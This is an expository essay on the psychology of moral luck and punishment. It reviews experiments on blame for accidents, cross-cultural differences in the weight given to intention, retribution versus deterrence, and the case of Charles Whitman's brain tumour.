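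Martin and Cushman's game separates intention from outcome. On the selfish die, one to four gave the roller everything, and five or six gave an equal split. The fair die reversed these results, so any number rolled would have produced the opposite outcome on the other die. A roller who picks the fair die and throws a five has therefore shown good intentions, but has also made the choice that cost the responder $2. Someone deciding whether to stay with that roller needs only the evidence of intentions, while someone assigning responsibility for the loss may also consider the effect of the choice.

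The model is far from a full account of blame. Its players differ only in skill, and Gerstenberg and colleagues say that a model of moral judgment would need types of people who differ in traits such as honesty and fairness. The model also uses participants' own opinions of each player's skill to predict their blame, which helps the fit. It includes the difference an act made because people care about that difference, but it doesn't explain why they care.

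### Accidents as lessons

Martin and Cushman's explanation is that punishment teaches. A partner may harm you without knowing it, or without realizing that more care would have prevented it. Punishing only bad intentions will never correct such a partner, but punishing bad results as well might lead them to avoid the harm next time. A project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, gives the example of a child who breaks a plate while setting the table. A mild scolding may make the child more careful. Thinking worse of the child's character would be pointless, because a judgment of character is supposed to predict behaviour, and one dropped plate predicts very little.

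If this account is right, people should stop punishing accidents that nobody could have controlled, such as a plate dropped during a seizure, because no lesson could prevent the next one. The same project found this pattern for punishment but not for judgments of character. The dissertation *The Adaptive Logic of Moral Luck* (2018) also reports that people punished accidents less when the person had no control. The account further predicts that people will punish onlookers who fail to punish, because onlookers need outside encouragement, but not victims, who gain directly when a partner reforms. People did this in the dissertation's experiments. Boehm found no mention of punishment for failing to punish in the ethnographies of his fifty foraging societies, so it may be easier to produce in experiments than in those societies.

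The dice games are poorly suited to teaching people through punishment. The players were anonymous and, at least in the later game, the punishers would not meet the other players again. A roller who picked the fair die and got a selfish result had already made the best choice available, so punishing that roller could only discourage fairness.

The fines also could not have changed a selfish roller's choice of die. The selfish die earned the roller an average of $3.33 and the fair die $2.67, a difference of 67 cents. The strictest responder would add $2 for picking the fair die and take $2 for picking the selfish one. That made a $4 difference, but it had only one chance in twelve of taking effect, so it was worth 33 cents on average. If a responder added and took the same amounts according to the result, the incentive would be only 11 cents, because changing dice lowers the chance of a selfish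 result only from two in three to one in three.

That last figure suggests a general weakness in the teaching account. When the punisher can see what someone chose, punishing the choice gives a stronger incentive than punishing the result. Punishing the result makes more sense when the choice is hidden, or when the wrongdoer needs to learn that a better choice existed.

Martin and Cushman accept that punishment fails to serve its purpose in their game. They think that responders are following a heuristic that evolved, or that people learned, in groups whose members met repeatedly. People seem to punish out of a desire for retribution, even if the function of punishment is to teach. Martin and Cushman argue that a crude rule might do better than careful thought because it saves time and effort and protects the punisher from a partner who refuses to learn. A punisher who calculated would see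 that further punishment was futile and give up, so the partner would benefit from refusing to learn.

Some evidence suggests that judging by results takes less mental effort than judging by intentions. Kupfer et al. describe experiments in which people judged harm while doing another mental task. They could still tell accidents from deliberate harm, but they judged the accidents more harshly than people who could concentrate did. Similarly, by four or five, children are less inclined to call accidental harm "naughty", but they keep basing punishment on results until about seven.

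The heuristic explains the error in the dice game, but it could also be used to excuse almost any failure to teach. A pilot study by Martin and Cushman is more troubling for the account. Punishers played a second round with the same partner, which should have made teaching worthwhile, yet almost nobody punished or rewarded. Participants said they feared the partner would retaliate. Their fear was sensible, since the partner would again control the money, and a parent scolding a child has much less to fear. Still, the punishment of accidents seen in the game where it was useless almost disappeared when it might have helped.

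Liddell and Kruschke's last experiment, with 258 students, is also hard to reconcile with Martin and Cushman's account. For some of the students, each contribution had a 50% chance of going through as intended and was otherwise replaced by a random number, so players could not prevent accidentally low contributions. On the teaching account, fines should have depended less on actual contributions in this version, but they did not. One possible defence is that players still controlled half of their contributions, and people may follow a crude rule based only on whether someone has some control in general. But expulsions also depended more on results in this version, even though a result that differed from the intention did not help predict how the player would behave next. This is a problem for the view that people choose partners by predicting their behaviour.

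The students were also not completely rigid in how they punished. When a player did not contribute more after a fine, they switched from fining to expelling that player. This supports the idea that fines are meant to change behaviour, since a sensible teacher would give up on someone who will not learn. It counts against the idea that people punish whether or not it changes behaviour, so that nobody can profit from being stubborn.

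Teaching also depends on how the learner interprets the punishment. MIT's *Learning from punishment* describes a toddler sent to time-out for biting a sibling. If biting seemed a reasonable tactic during the squabble, the toddler may think the punishment unfair and not learn the lesson. A roller who loses money after picking the fair die has even more reason to think the punishment unfair. Teaching someone also may not require hurting them. *Punishment: Incentive or Communication?* (2020) reports that people expect a punishment that sends a message without leaving the wrongdoer worse off to work as well as one that does leave them worse off. The teaching account therefore explains a scolding over a plate much better than it explains why Matt gets life in prison.

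### Could it simply be a mistake?

The main rival view is that moral luck is an error of judgment with no function of its own. Kneer and Machery used a story in *No luck for moral luck* about a mother who is bathing her two-year-old son when the phone rings. She tells him to stand near the tub and leaves the room for five minutes. In one version he is still standing there when she returns, and in the other he has drowned.

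When 95 people read both versions, 87% blamed the two mothers equally. People who read only one version blamed the mother more if the boy had drowned. The first result suggests that most people would regard this difference in blame as a mistake. In a further experiment, those who read about the drowning put the chance of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% among those who read the harmless version. They were also more inclined to say that the mother should have seen the danger, though they did not think she had actually known more. This looks like hindsight bias, the tendency to think that whatever happened was likely all along.

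The effect of outcomes on punishment is more persistent. Only 64% of the people who read both versions assigned the two mothers equal punishment. Kneer and Skoczen, in *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, found a similar difference between blame and punishment in experiments with 2,043 people. One of their stories was about a strawberry farmer who spent the money for flood protection on better kitchens for her workers. When a flood killed a worker and his two children, people thought it had been more foreseeable and the farmer more negligent. These judgments accounted for nearly all the extra blame but only about a third of the extra punishment. They call the effect on blame a bias, but do not say the same about punishment.

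The dice games leave very little room for hindsight bias. Everyone knows the chances, and a bad throw of the fair die gives no one reason to think it was riskier than it looked. Responders still took results into account when punishing. They might have been making a simpler mistake and punishing because they were upset at losing money. Martin and Cushman reply that upset people would also have abandoned unlucky partners. This reply is good but not decisive, because taking money from someone vents anger more directly than choosing a partner for the next round.

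The dice also leave out carelessness, which matters in most real accidents. Taking more care when throwing a fair die doesn't make a bad result less likely. *They Should Have Known Better* discusses a story that Martin and Cushman presented to people online in 2016. A woman named Cynthia drives through a large pile of leaves because her little brother asks her to, and kills two children who were hiding in it. She meant no harm, but a reader may well think she should have considered what could be in the pile.

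Sarin and Cushman, in *Why do we punish negligent behaviors?*, tested how much carelessness matters by itself. People punished careless agents whether or not any harm followed, and punished them more than careful agents who caused harm. That fits the idea that punishment serves to change how people think and behave, but outcomes mattered less here than the dice games suggest. In *One thought too few*, Sarin and Cushman (2024) argue that an excessive focus on outcomes explains many, but not all, cases in which people punish negligence, and they look for an adaptive reason to punish it.

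Punishing accidents may be unfair even if it is useful. Cushman, who favours the teaching account, told the Harvard Gazette (2009) that people and policymakers should ask "whether it might be fairer to focus on intent". Kneer and Skoczen tried several ways to reduce the effect of hindsight. The most successful was having an expert state how likely the harm had been before it happened, as courts sometimes do. Such testimony should bring blame closer to what a defendant could have foreseen. It would probably affect Matt's sentence much less, since the responders in the dice games knew the exact odds and still punished bad luck.

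## Accidental harm judged in different societies

Psychologists who study how people judge accidents have mostly questioned people in rich Western countries, where intention also matters a good deal in law. If humans inherited the habit of asking whether a harm was deliberate, people in other societies should have it too. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) tested this prediction in ten societies on six continents. Eight were small-scale societies, including the Hadza of Tanzania, the Himba of Namibia and Angola, and villagers on the Fijian island of Yasawa. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine.

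### Four wrongs in ten places

The 322 participants heard short stories about someone who hit another person, took another person's bag, poisoned a village well or ate forbidden food. In some versions he did it deliberately, and in others by accident, for example because he mistook the bag for his own. Other versions didn't state his intention but gave him a reason to do it (he had seen expensive things in the bag) or a reason not to (he had seen nothing of value). Participants rated how bad the act was, whether he should be punished or rewarded, and what others would think of him.

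Having a reason to do wrong affected the ratings about as much as doing it deliberately, so the researchers combined these versions as "high intent" and the other two as "low intent". Across all ten societies, high intent multiplied the odds of a harsher rating by five, though the size of the effect varied with the kind of wrong. The last column below illustrates each effect by assuming that half of all listeners gave the low-intent version a certain harsh rating.

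| Wrong | High intent multiplied the odds by | Share giving that rating to the high-intent version |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | 20 | 95% |
| Poisoning a well | 7 | 88% |
| Eating forbidden food | 1.5 | 60% |

Intention mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. It made no clear overall difference in Yasawa or among the Himba, and the Hadza gave it little or no weight when judging theft and poisoning. The societies differed most in how much intention mattered for theft. They hardly differed on forbidden food, where it mattered little anywhere.

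Each society had only about 32 participants, so roughly 16 people in each heard a high-intent version of any one wrong. With so few people, a real but modest effect could easily go unnoticed.

A second set of stories, all about a man who hits someone, tested which excuses people accept. People in every society were more lenient if he was defending himself or had to get past someone to reach a bucket and put out a fire. In Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, people even praised self-defence. People there also largely excused a man with a history of mental illness, and one who thought he was breaking up a fight when the others were only playing. In Yasawa, neither excuse made people more lenient. No society excused a man who sincerely believed that hitting weak people is good for them because it toughens them up.

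Barrett and colleagues conclude that intentions and circumstances affect moral judgment everywhere, but to different degrees. The evidence from excuses is a little weaker than it seems, because some excuses rest on things a bystander can see, such as an attacker's knife or a fire, without guessing what anyone is thinking. The societies disagreed about the mistaken fight, where the excuse depends entirely on what the man believed.

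### Whether everyone heard the same story

In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber (2016) doubted that the answers were comparable. He pointed out that the Yasawans rated all four wrongs about equally mildly, and may have thought that pointing to the middle of the scale was the proper way to answer. The theft story also takes place among strangers, whereas nearly all Yasawans know each other. They find it more acceptable to steal from an expensive tourist resort than from another villager.

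Clark Barrett conceded in reply that differences in interpretation might explain "some, much, or all" of the variation. He thought the data were worth publishing anyway, and that it was better to offer no explanation than to make one up.

Sperber's point about theft is a good one, but the point about the scale can't be the whole explanation. People who always pointed to the middle would not have been more lenient about self-defence, and the Yasawans were. *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies*, by McNamara, Willard and colleagues, compared indigenous Fijians from Yasawa with Fijians of Indian descent and with North Americans. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (Barrett and Saxe, 2021) reports that the indigenous Fijians judged accidental harm more harshly than the other groups. They gave intentions more weight when the researchers first prompted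 them to think about thoughts, so they were evidently able to take intentions into account.

### Kinship and guessing at other minds

Curtin, Barrett and colleagues, in *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment*, tried to explain the differences by how much kinship organises people's lives. Their index of kinship intensity includes cousin marriage, polygamy, extended families living together and lineage membership. In the data from the ten societies, people gave less weight to intentions where kinship was more intense.

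One reason they suggest is that people with few partners to choose from gain little by working out anyone's intentions. In a village where everyone shares relatives and obligations, even a man inclined to steal may behave well, and his family ties predict his behavior better than his private wishes do. This fits the dice experiments, in which people relied most on intention when deciding whether to keep a partner. Barrett and Saxe reply that people who can't avoid someone can still choose how to treat him, and that a relative's malice matters a great deal to anyone who can't get away from him.

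Another suggestion is that ignoring intent gives clans less to feud over. If a member of one clan kills a member of another, both clans may agree about what happened, but his own clan is sure it was an accident and the victim's clan is sure it was murder. Judging him only by the death removes that dispute. This is a form of *strict liability*, which holds people responsible for harm whether or not they intended or foresaw it. Curtin and colleagues searched ethnographies of 146 societies and found enough information on 38. Strict liability was clearly present in 16 of those and partly present in 10, mostly as a rule about deaths.

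The Hadza seem to fit the kinship explanation poorly. Curtin and colleagues describe mobile hunter-gatherers as having wide, loose kin networks, so one would expect the Hadza to pay more attention to intention than they did. Ten societies are also very few for separating the effects of kinship from those of other differences between places such as Los Angeles and a Himba camp. Barrett and colleagues mention that large societies often leave disputes to outsiders who apply explicit standards of evidence, which could produce more elaborate rules about intention.

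Some Pacific societies also have norms against guessing at other people's thoughts. Among the Bosavi of Papua New Guinea, adults correct a child who says that someone is sad, and tell the child to say that the person is crying. Anthropologists call the belief that nobody can know another's mind *opacity of mind*. The anthropologist Alan Rumsey found that the Ku Waru, also of Papua New Guinea, pay attention to intentions even though they express this belief. In legal disputes, they say that only God can know why a person did something, as a warning against believing what people claim about their own motives. Ku Waru parents and children also talk about lying and deceit far more than North American ones do.

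Barrett and Saxe argue against ranking whole societies by how much they care about intentions. Americans also ignore intention when they judge speeding, or when they think a company should pay for an accident its truck caused. People who depend on scarce water may feel that anyone who puts something into a well should check it first. They would then condemn someone who poisoned the well by accident for carelessness, which is a judgment about his state of mind.

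Their statistical argument is less convincing. They note that societies differed about twice as much in how severely they judged particular wrongs as in how much weight they gave to intention. But one society can judge theft much more harshly than another and still excuse accidental theft just as readily. It is more useful to note that the effect of intention varied about as much between societies as between kinds of wrong. So both the society and the kind of wrong affect how much intention counts, and neither clearly matters more.

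### Incest and broken buckets in Madagascar

One community can treat intention as irrelevant to one wrong and decisive for another. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, draw on their long fieldwork in three regions of Madagascar. People there call incest *loza*, meaning calamity, and expect it to make crops fail, canoes overturn and children die. Distant relatives may not know they are related until such misfortunes reveal it. The misfortunes also strike people who had no part in the incest, and many innocent people must share the cost and danger of the rituals that put things right.

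The anthropologists told a couple of people a story about a brother and sister, separated at birth, who meet as adults and have sex. The listeners said the siblings were not at fault, because they didn't know they were related, but that terrible misfortune would still strike their children and families.

Intention matters in everyday wrongs. Someone who stumbles over a neighbour's bucket and breaks it apologises and replaces it. If they kicked it over on purpose, they must still replace it, but can also expect a fight and a hearing before the village assembly, which may order further compensation.

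Ancestral food taboos are less clear-cut. Fifteen adults considered the case of an abandoned baby whose adoptive parents do not know that his birth family has a taboo on pork or chicken. Twelve said the taboo would not affect him, mostly because he would not know about it. The other three thought eating the food would make him ill or mad.

Astuti and Bloch conclude that people who discuss incest are asking both who is to blame and how the community can deal with the calamity and repair the damage. Blame depends on what the couple knew, so people condemn young couples who ignore their elders' warnings. The couple's knowledge makes no difference to the second question. Astuti and Bloch think this second concern is so strong because incest seems to attack kinship, and with it every rule that people live by.

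The evidence comes from conversations and years of living among the Malagasy, so it doesn't show how many of them think this way. Still, the distinction helps explain why Enga magistrates ignore intention when they set compensation. The magistrates' reason is much the same as the Malagasy reason for replacing a bucket broken by accident. The distinction also raises a doubt about the ten-society study. A listener who calls a poisoned well "very bad" may be judging the harm to the village's water rather than the man who poisoned it, although this is less likely when the listener also wants him punished.

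### Weighing costs and benefits

Kupfer et al. try to explain all this variation with one inherited system. On their account, people consider a wrongdoer's mental state when they expect the benefits of doing so to exceed the effort and social risks, and then weigh it differently depending on the situation. For example, learning that a harm was accidental reduced blame less among strong partisans in the United States when the wrongdoer was from the other party. Laws also tend not to require intention where it is hard to prove or where the activity, such as keeping tigers, is very dangerous.

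The account fits Madagascar well, because finding out what a couple knew helps to decide whom to blame but does nothing to save the crops. It fits the ten-society study less well. The storyteller told people that the act was an accident, so learning this took no effort, yet some listeners gave it little weight. Kupfer et al. can answer that excusing someone has its own risks, or that people carry habits from daily life into an interview.

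The larger difficulty is that the same potential gains and losses could explain opposite judgments. A poisoned well might make people eager to know what the man intended, since a deliberate poisoner is worth avoiding. It might also make them refuse all excuses, since a second accident would be too dangerous. To test the account, researchers have to measure what people stand to gain or lose separately from the judgments they want to explain. The kinship index is a start, because it is based on marriage and household customs.

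If Kupfer et al. are right, people evolved a way to switch between crude and careful judgment. "Heuristic" then describes only the crude kind, such as judging by the outcome alone. Errors should appear where people keep ignoring intention even though it is easy to discover and useful to know.

### Learning to follow and enforce rules

In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes (2023) argues that natural selection gave humans no special mental machinery for social rules, only general processes that have many other uses and that other animals share. Children build the rest, including explicit thinking about rules, from reasoning and from understanding other minds as they deal with the people around them. Heyes calls the result a "cognitive gadget". On the view Heyes rejects, inherited mechanisms lead people to learn their local group's rules, want to follow them and punish those who don't. Supporters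 of that view point out that every culture has norms and that three-year-olds protest when a puppet does something differently from an adult.

The differences between the ten societies don't settle the matter in Heyes's favour, because those who believe in inherited machinery also think that people learn the content of their norms. "An accident is no excuse for theft" could be part of that content. Bosavi children start talking about feelings although adults rarely do so in front of them, which suggests that some interest in other minds needs little teaching. This counts against the view that people learn to consider minds only by being taught, but it doesn't show that they also inherit machinery specifically for norms.

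A learned rule can still be a functional heuristic if groups keep and teach it because of what it does. If responsibility is such a rule, calling it an evolved heuristic is mainly a claim about cultural evolution. Its errors should then reflect a society's recent history more than life in ancient foraging bands, and the rule could change within a few generations. Curtin and colleagues suspect that something like this happened in the West, where law began to focus on states of mind during the Middle Ages.

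### Gibson's reply

Gibson holds that people took intention into account from the time they first judged one another responsible. Cultural diversity is an obvious objection, since intention hardly looks fundamental if whole societies ignore it. Gibson somewhat overstates the objection by listing the Hadza among peoples whose judgments show no significant effect of intention. The study of ten societies found an overall effect in all of them except Yasawa and the Himba.

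Gibson replies that the infants in Hamlin's puppet experiments already judged by intention. Children everywhere may therefore start out caring about intention, and in some societies learn to care less about it as they grow up. This would reverse the psychologist Jean Piaget's older theory that children judge first by outcomes and later by intentions.

The reply makes sense of the Bosavi children, whose elders discourage them from talking about what others feel. But a preference between puppets is closer to choosing a partner than to blaming someone. The ten-society study also gives reason for caution, because its ratings of punishment and reputation rose and fell together. If intention matters mainly for choosing partners, it should have affected reputation more than punishment. However, the reputation question was about what other people would think, not whom the listener would choose to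 work with.

Gibson suggests testing Yasawan, Hadza and Himba infants. If the infants ignored intention, the reply would fail. If they took it into account, early humans might still have learned to disregard it before they were old enough to punish anyone, as some adults apparently do now.

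## Punishment the wrongdoer never learns of

A villager who wants to punish a man for poisoning the well may hope to stop him from doing it again, or may simply think he deserves to suffer. Most punishments serve both aims, so watching people punish doesn't tell us which one motivates them. In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014) separated the two by letting people punish a cheat who would never learn of the punishment.

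### Open and hidden punishment

The experimenters recruited 259 people, of whom 111, all men, played the punisher. In each game, the punisher and a bystander got five Swiss francs each and could entrust the money to a third player, the trustee. The experimenters multiplied the entrusted money, and the trustee could return half of the new total, a quarter of it or nothing. If five francs became 20, for example, a fair trustee returned 10. If the trustee returned nothing, the other player lost the five francs.

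The punisher then got another five francs and could spend any of it to take twice as much from the trustee. In some games the trustee had decided how to treat the punisher, and in others how to treat the bystander, while a computer set what the remaining player got back. In open games, the trustee learned whether the punisher had taken money, while in hidden games the trustee got only a final payment. Trustees didn't know how much they had originally received, so they couldn't work out from this payment whether anyone had punished them. The punishers had to pass a quiz showing that they understood this.

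Each man played 54 games with different people. Crockett and colleagues use Cohen's *d* to report how strongly the trustee's fairness affected punishment. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Effect of the trustee's fairness on | Open | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Whether victims punished | 1.08 | 0.61 |
| How much victims spent | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Whether third parties punished | 0.89 | 0.56 |
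| How much third parties spent | 0.70 | 0.47 |

So the men punished cheats more than fair trustees even when the cheats would never learn of it. The evidence is weakest for the amount third parties spent on secret punishment, where the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A wish to level earnings can't explain all of the hidden punishment, because both victims and third parties punished trustees more for choosing to return nothing than when the computer had made that choice for them.

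However, punishing cost the men little, because only one of the 54 games counted for payment. A franc spent on punishment cost them less than two centimes on average. If they got satisfaction from deciding to punish, a fairly weak desire for revenge would have been enough to make them do it.

The gap between open and hidden punishment measures how much more people will pay to punish a cheat when he will find out. They may want him to know because this could deter him, or, as Crockett and colleagues acknowledge, because learning that someone has punished you is unpleasant. Hidden punishment therefore gives a minimum for the retributive motive, and the gap gives a maximum for the deterrent one. The retributive motive was stronger in victims than in third parties, while the gap was about the same in both.

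*The motivational basis of third-party punishment in children* (Twardawski and Hilbig, 2020) describes a version of the game adapted for 238 German schoolchildren aged about ten, who only imagined the other players. The researchers concluded that the children punished partly for retribution, partly to stop the offender from doing it again and partly to discourage a bystander from copying him. But every child played the hidden version before the versions in which the offender or the bystander found out, so some of the difference in punishment between versions could come from the order.

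Another experiment tested whether people punish more when they expect to see the results. *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* describes a public goods game in which some players knew they would later learn whether the others regretted their contributions and what they would do in future. Among the 203 players who had understood the game, those expecting this information did not punish more than the rest. This is weak evidence against a deterrent motive, because free riders learned of their losses in both versions, and someone can want to deter a free rider without needing to find out whether the punishment worked.

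### What people say and what they do

Crockett and colleagues also asked the punishers why they had punished. On a five-point scale, the men rated deterrent reasons at 3.06 on average and retributive reasons at 1.75. Men who gave deterrent reasons tended to spend more when punishment was open, but the men's ratings of retributive reasons were unrelated to how much they punished in secret.

Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002), in *Why Do We Punish?*, found a similar mismatch when Princeton students sentenced imaginary criminals. In their first study, 336 students each read about one crime. To vary how much punishment the criminal deserved, the researchers changed either the crime (embezzling money or illegally dumping toxic waste) or the motive for embezzling (to help underpaid factory workers overseas or to pay for gambling and a lavish life). They also varied details that mattered only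 for deterrence, such as how hard the crime was to detect or how much publicity the sentence would get.

Punishments for the less deserving criminals averaged 4.1 on a seven-point scale of severity, and those for the more deserving averaged 5.4, or roughly several months in jail compared with just over a year. The details that mattered for deterrence changed the average by about a tenth of a point. Sunstein found that detection likewise made little difference to awards of damages.

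In a second study, 329 students noticed these details, rating the hard-to-detect crimes as much harder to detect, but again ignored the difference when choosing a sentence. Carlsmith and colleagues then asked 96 of them to sentence the same criminal twice more, once as a believer in desert and once as a believer in deterrence. Their desert sentences almost matched their original ones (3.7 and 3.8). Their deterrence sentences were a point higher, whatever the circumstances of the crime. The students seem to have understood deterrence simply as more punishment.

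In the third study, 351 students rated their support for both philosophies. They supported desert slightly more than deterrence, at 5.4 out of seven compared with 4.7, although the paper's summary refers to "strongly stated preferences for deterrence". When dividing up a company's resources, they favoured prevention, giving 5.5 to preventing future crimes and 4.2 to catching the culprit. But they gave no more to prevention when the crime was hard to detect, and their sentences again followed desert.

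Deterrence could also explain the difference in punishment between embezzlement and toxic waste, because serious crimes are more worth preventing. It explains much less well why the students were lenient towards an embezzler with a generous motive, since the crime was the same.

Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson (2000), in *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment*, varied how likely offenders were to commit similar crimes again. This didn't affect the sentences participants chose, except when a brain tumour had caused the violence.

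Carlsmith and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people think about deterrence when they consider crime in general and about what the offender deserves when they face a particular criminal. Later work with nationally representative samples fits this suggestion. *On Justifying Punishment* (Carlsmith, 2008) reports that people support laws designed to deter but reject their consequences.

### Offering victims something else

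In most of these experiments people could only punish or do nothing. Heffner and FeldmanHall (2019), in *Why we don't always punish*, also offered victims compensation. In their first experiment, 150 Americans recruited online received unfair offers for splitting a dollar, such as 90 cents for the proposer and 10 for themselves. They were really playing against a computer. They could reverse the split, which in this example punished the proposer by leaving him 10 cents and gave the victim 90, or they could leave the proposer alone and accept some compensation.

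When the compensation was tiny, nearly everyone reversed the split, which self-interest alone could explain. When both options gave the victim 90 cents, the share who punished fell by almost 50 percentage points, and most chose not to punish. In other rounds, victims received 90 cents either way and could also take from 10 to 80 cents from the proposer. Most still declined, and the size of the possible penalty made no clear difference.

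People can still want to punish when they are compensated. In a second experiment, 200 people could freely set both their own payment and the proposer's. They raised their own, but they also left the proposer with only about 50 cents on average. After a 90–10 offer, that meant taking away about 40 cents, although they gained nothing by it. They may have thought the proposer was entitled to only half the dollar.

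The seriousness of the crime also matters. In a third experiment, 134 people imagined being the victim of 29 crimes, from disorderly conduct to murder. They wanted more compensation and more punishment for worse crimes, but the wish for punishment grew faster, and for the most serious crimes it was clearly stronger than the wish for compensation.

It is unclear whether outsiders share the victims' preference. PsyPost quotes Jay Van Bavel, who worked with FeldmanHall on earlier experiments, as saying that third parties make decisions "at odds with the wishes of victims". But in Heffner and FeldmanHall's first experiment, people deciding for someone else made much the same choices as victims.

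In all these games, the extra money came from the experimenter. A Mentawai thief has to supply the second pig himself, so his victim both gets compensation and sees him suffer a loss. The victims in Heffner and FeldmanHall's study had to choose whether the proposer lost money or kept 90 cents, which makes their leniency more surprising.

### How a costly revenge can pay

Even if punishers only want wrongdoers to suffer, the function of that desire may still be to deter wrongdoing. Someone who seeks revenge regardless of the consequences can deter others better than someone who weighs the consequences carefully.

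Suppose a goat is worth 5 to whoever has it. Revenge on a thief harms the thief by 8 and the owner by a further 7, counting the owner's risk of injury.

| What happens | Thief | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | 0 | 0 |
| Theft without revenge | 5 | −5 |
| Theft and revenge | −3 | −12 |

Once the goat has been stolen, an owner who weighs consequences will not take revenge, because revenge would take him from −5 to −12. A thief who expects this will steal the goat. The owner could threaten revenge beforehand, but the thief knows the owner would have no reason to carry it out.

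If the owner is known for a temper that makes him retaliate even when it harms him, the thief expects to end up with −3 and leaves the goat alone. The angry owner keeps his goat and never has to take revenge. He does better than the calm owner because he is willing to take revenge that would leave him worse off.

An owner gains from being vengeful only if thieves can tell that he is. If they can't, thieves gain by stealing unless more than five owners in eight are vengeful. Below that level they rob everyone, and vengeful owners lose 12 each time while calm ones lose 5. Above it they rob no one, so calm owners are as safe as vengeful ones. Anger therefore benefits the angry person most when it shows in his face or gives him a reputation.

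Some thieves will still misjudge a vengeful owner. If every would-be thief robs a calm owner, the vengeful one is better off as long as fewer than 5 in 12 would-be thieves, about 42%, rob him.

*Brutality Under Cover of Ambiguity* mentions accounts of this kind, in which retribution sends a "don't-mess-with-me" signal. Bone and Raihani also say that a desire for revenge, which they contrast with a desire for equality, is arguably a sign that punishment serves to deter.

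On this explanation, hidden punishment is an error, because the punisher gives something up and nobody is warned. People might still have the motive to punish in secret if secret revenge was rare when the motive evolved, which is plausible for small bands but hard to check. Crockett and colleagues point out that many evolutionary models don't need the target to know. In these models, punishment works by leaving cheats with fewer descendants, and a secret loss does that as well as an open one. But these models leave it unclear why people pay more to punish when the cheat will find out, which deterrence explains more easily.

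### Results that would count against deterrence

The fact that people punish in secret cannot by itself confirm the deterrence account, because the account could have explained the opposite result too. Its defenders can say that anger has to ignore consequences to be credible. If people had refused to punish in secret, defenders could have said that selection had shaped anger precisely enough to avoid useless punishment. The deterrence account therefore needs support from other evidence.

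If anger evolved to protect the angry person, it should depend on how the offender is likely to treat that person. Krasnow et al. (2016) tested this and found that when punishers didn't know how someone would treat them, they inferred it from how that person treated others, and this inference predicted whether they punished. When they did know, how the person treated them mattered more than how the person treated others. This result fits the idea that anger defends personal interests better than the idea that punishment evolved to uphold norms for the whole group.

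The compensation experiments are some evidence against the deterrence account. A victim who is content with the experimenter's money while the proposer keeps 90 cents gives the next proposer no reason to be fair. A defender of the account can reply that a dollar is too little to fight over. If so, people should be more likely to insist on punishment when the stakes are higher. Their responses to imagined crimes fit that prediction, but experiments with serious losses would be much stronger evidence.

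In *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026) had 2,010 people in Britain and the United States play six games in which another player might steal 20 pence. In most of the games, they could pay 10 pence to reduce that player's earnings by 30 pence. About 43% never punished anyone. Another 13% punished exactly as people who cared about unequal earnings would, for example when the theft left the thief richer than the victim. Fewer than 1% punished exactly as the researchers expected of someone trying to deter thefts from themselves.

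These figures exaggerate the contrast. About 40% of the players fitted none of the patterns, and players had to choose punishment four times to fit the deterrent pattern but only once to fit one of the equality patterns. Claessens and colleagues also expected a vengeful player to punish even when a computer had decided on the theft, whereas Crockett and colleagues would count someone who punished only deliberate thefts as possibly retributive. The later study therefore cannot separate retribution from deterrence as Crockett and colleagues define them. It does make levelling a serious rival explanation. If people don't punish a thief who is still poorer than his victim, punishment will do little to deter poor thieves.

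Claessens and colleagues also note that people cooperate more when others can punish them, but that those who are punished do not reliably stop cheating. This is consistent with the goat example, where the threat of revenge deters thieves before they steal anything. But if thieves robbed people with a known temper as often as they robbed similar people without one, revenge would only add to the victims' losses, and deterring thieves could not be the purpose of their anger.

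## A killer with a brain tumour

The threat of revenge can deter only people who are able to hold themselves back. On the evening of 31 July 1966, Charles Whitman, a 25-year-old student and former Marine in Austin, Texas, typed a letter suggesting that he no longer could. He wrote that he had been "a victim of many unusual and irrational thoughts" and asked for an autopsy to see whether he had "any visible physical disorder". That night he killed his mother and his wife. The next day he took several guns up the University of Texas tower and shot at people for 96 minutes, killing 13 and wounding more than 30, until the police killed him. A pathologist found a tumour in his brain.

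Many people who hear about the tumour feel less sure that Whitman deserved punishment. If people hold one another responsible because it is useful, excusing people should be useful too. If a tumour can excuse a killer, it is fair to ask why his genes or his violent father can't.

### What the tumour may have done

Whitman's papers, which Anna Langman transcribed in *Charles Whitman's Notes and Letters* (2026), suggest deliberation rather than a sudden frenzy. He had decided to kill his wife "after much thought". He dated the letter 6:45 p.m., hours before either killing, but the typed part already refers to killing his mother in the past tense. Friends interrupted his typing, and he continued by hand at three in the morning, when both women were dead. He said he could think of no specific reason for killing his wife, but also that he no longer found the world worth living in and did not want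 to leave her to suffer in it alone.

Four months earlier, Whitman had seen a university psychiatrist, Maurice Heatly, once. Nautilus' *How Should Society Judge a Defendant with a Brain Tumor?* (2017) quotes Heatly's notes, which describe him as "oozing with hostility" and record that Whitman had thought of going up the tower with a deer rifle and shooting people.

Doctors disagreed about the tumour from the start. SchoolShooters.info's *Charles Whitman* quotes the autopsy report as finding "no correlation with psychosis". The governor of Texas then appointed a task force, whose neuropathologist thought the tumour, untreated, would have killed Whitman within a year. According to The Daily Texan's *Fifty years later brain tumor possible cause* (2016), which reprints an article from September 1966, the task force said the tumour's link to the killings "cannot be established with clarity", but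 that the tumour "conceivably could have contributed" to a loss of control.

The killings had other possible causes. The Daily Texan's *Play deprivation seen as one of the factors* (2016) reports that the task force's pathologists found no evidence of a clinical neurological abnormality, while its psychiatrists pointed to Whitman's family. His father had once thrown a Coke bottle at his head for playing the piano badly, and his parents had recently separated. Whitman had also been abusing amphetamines (Michigan Public, 2016), although the task force found no sign of drug toxicity on the day.

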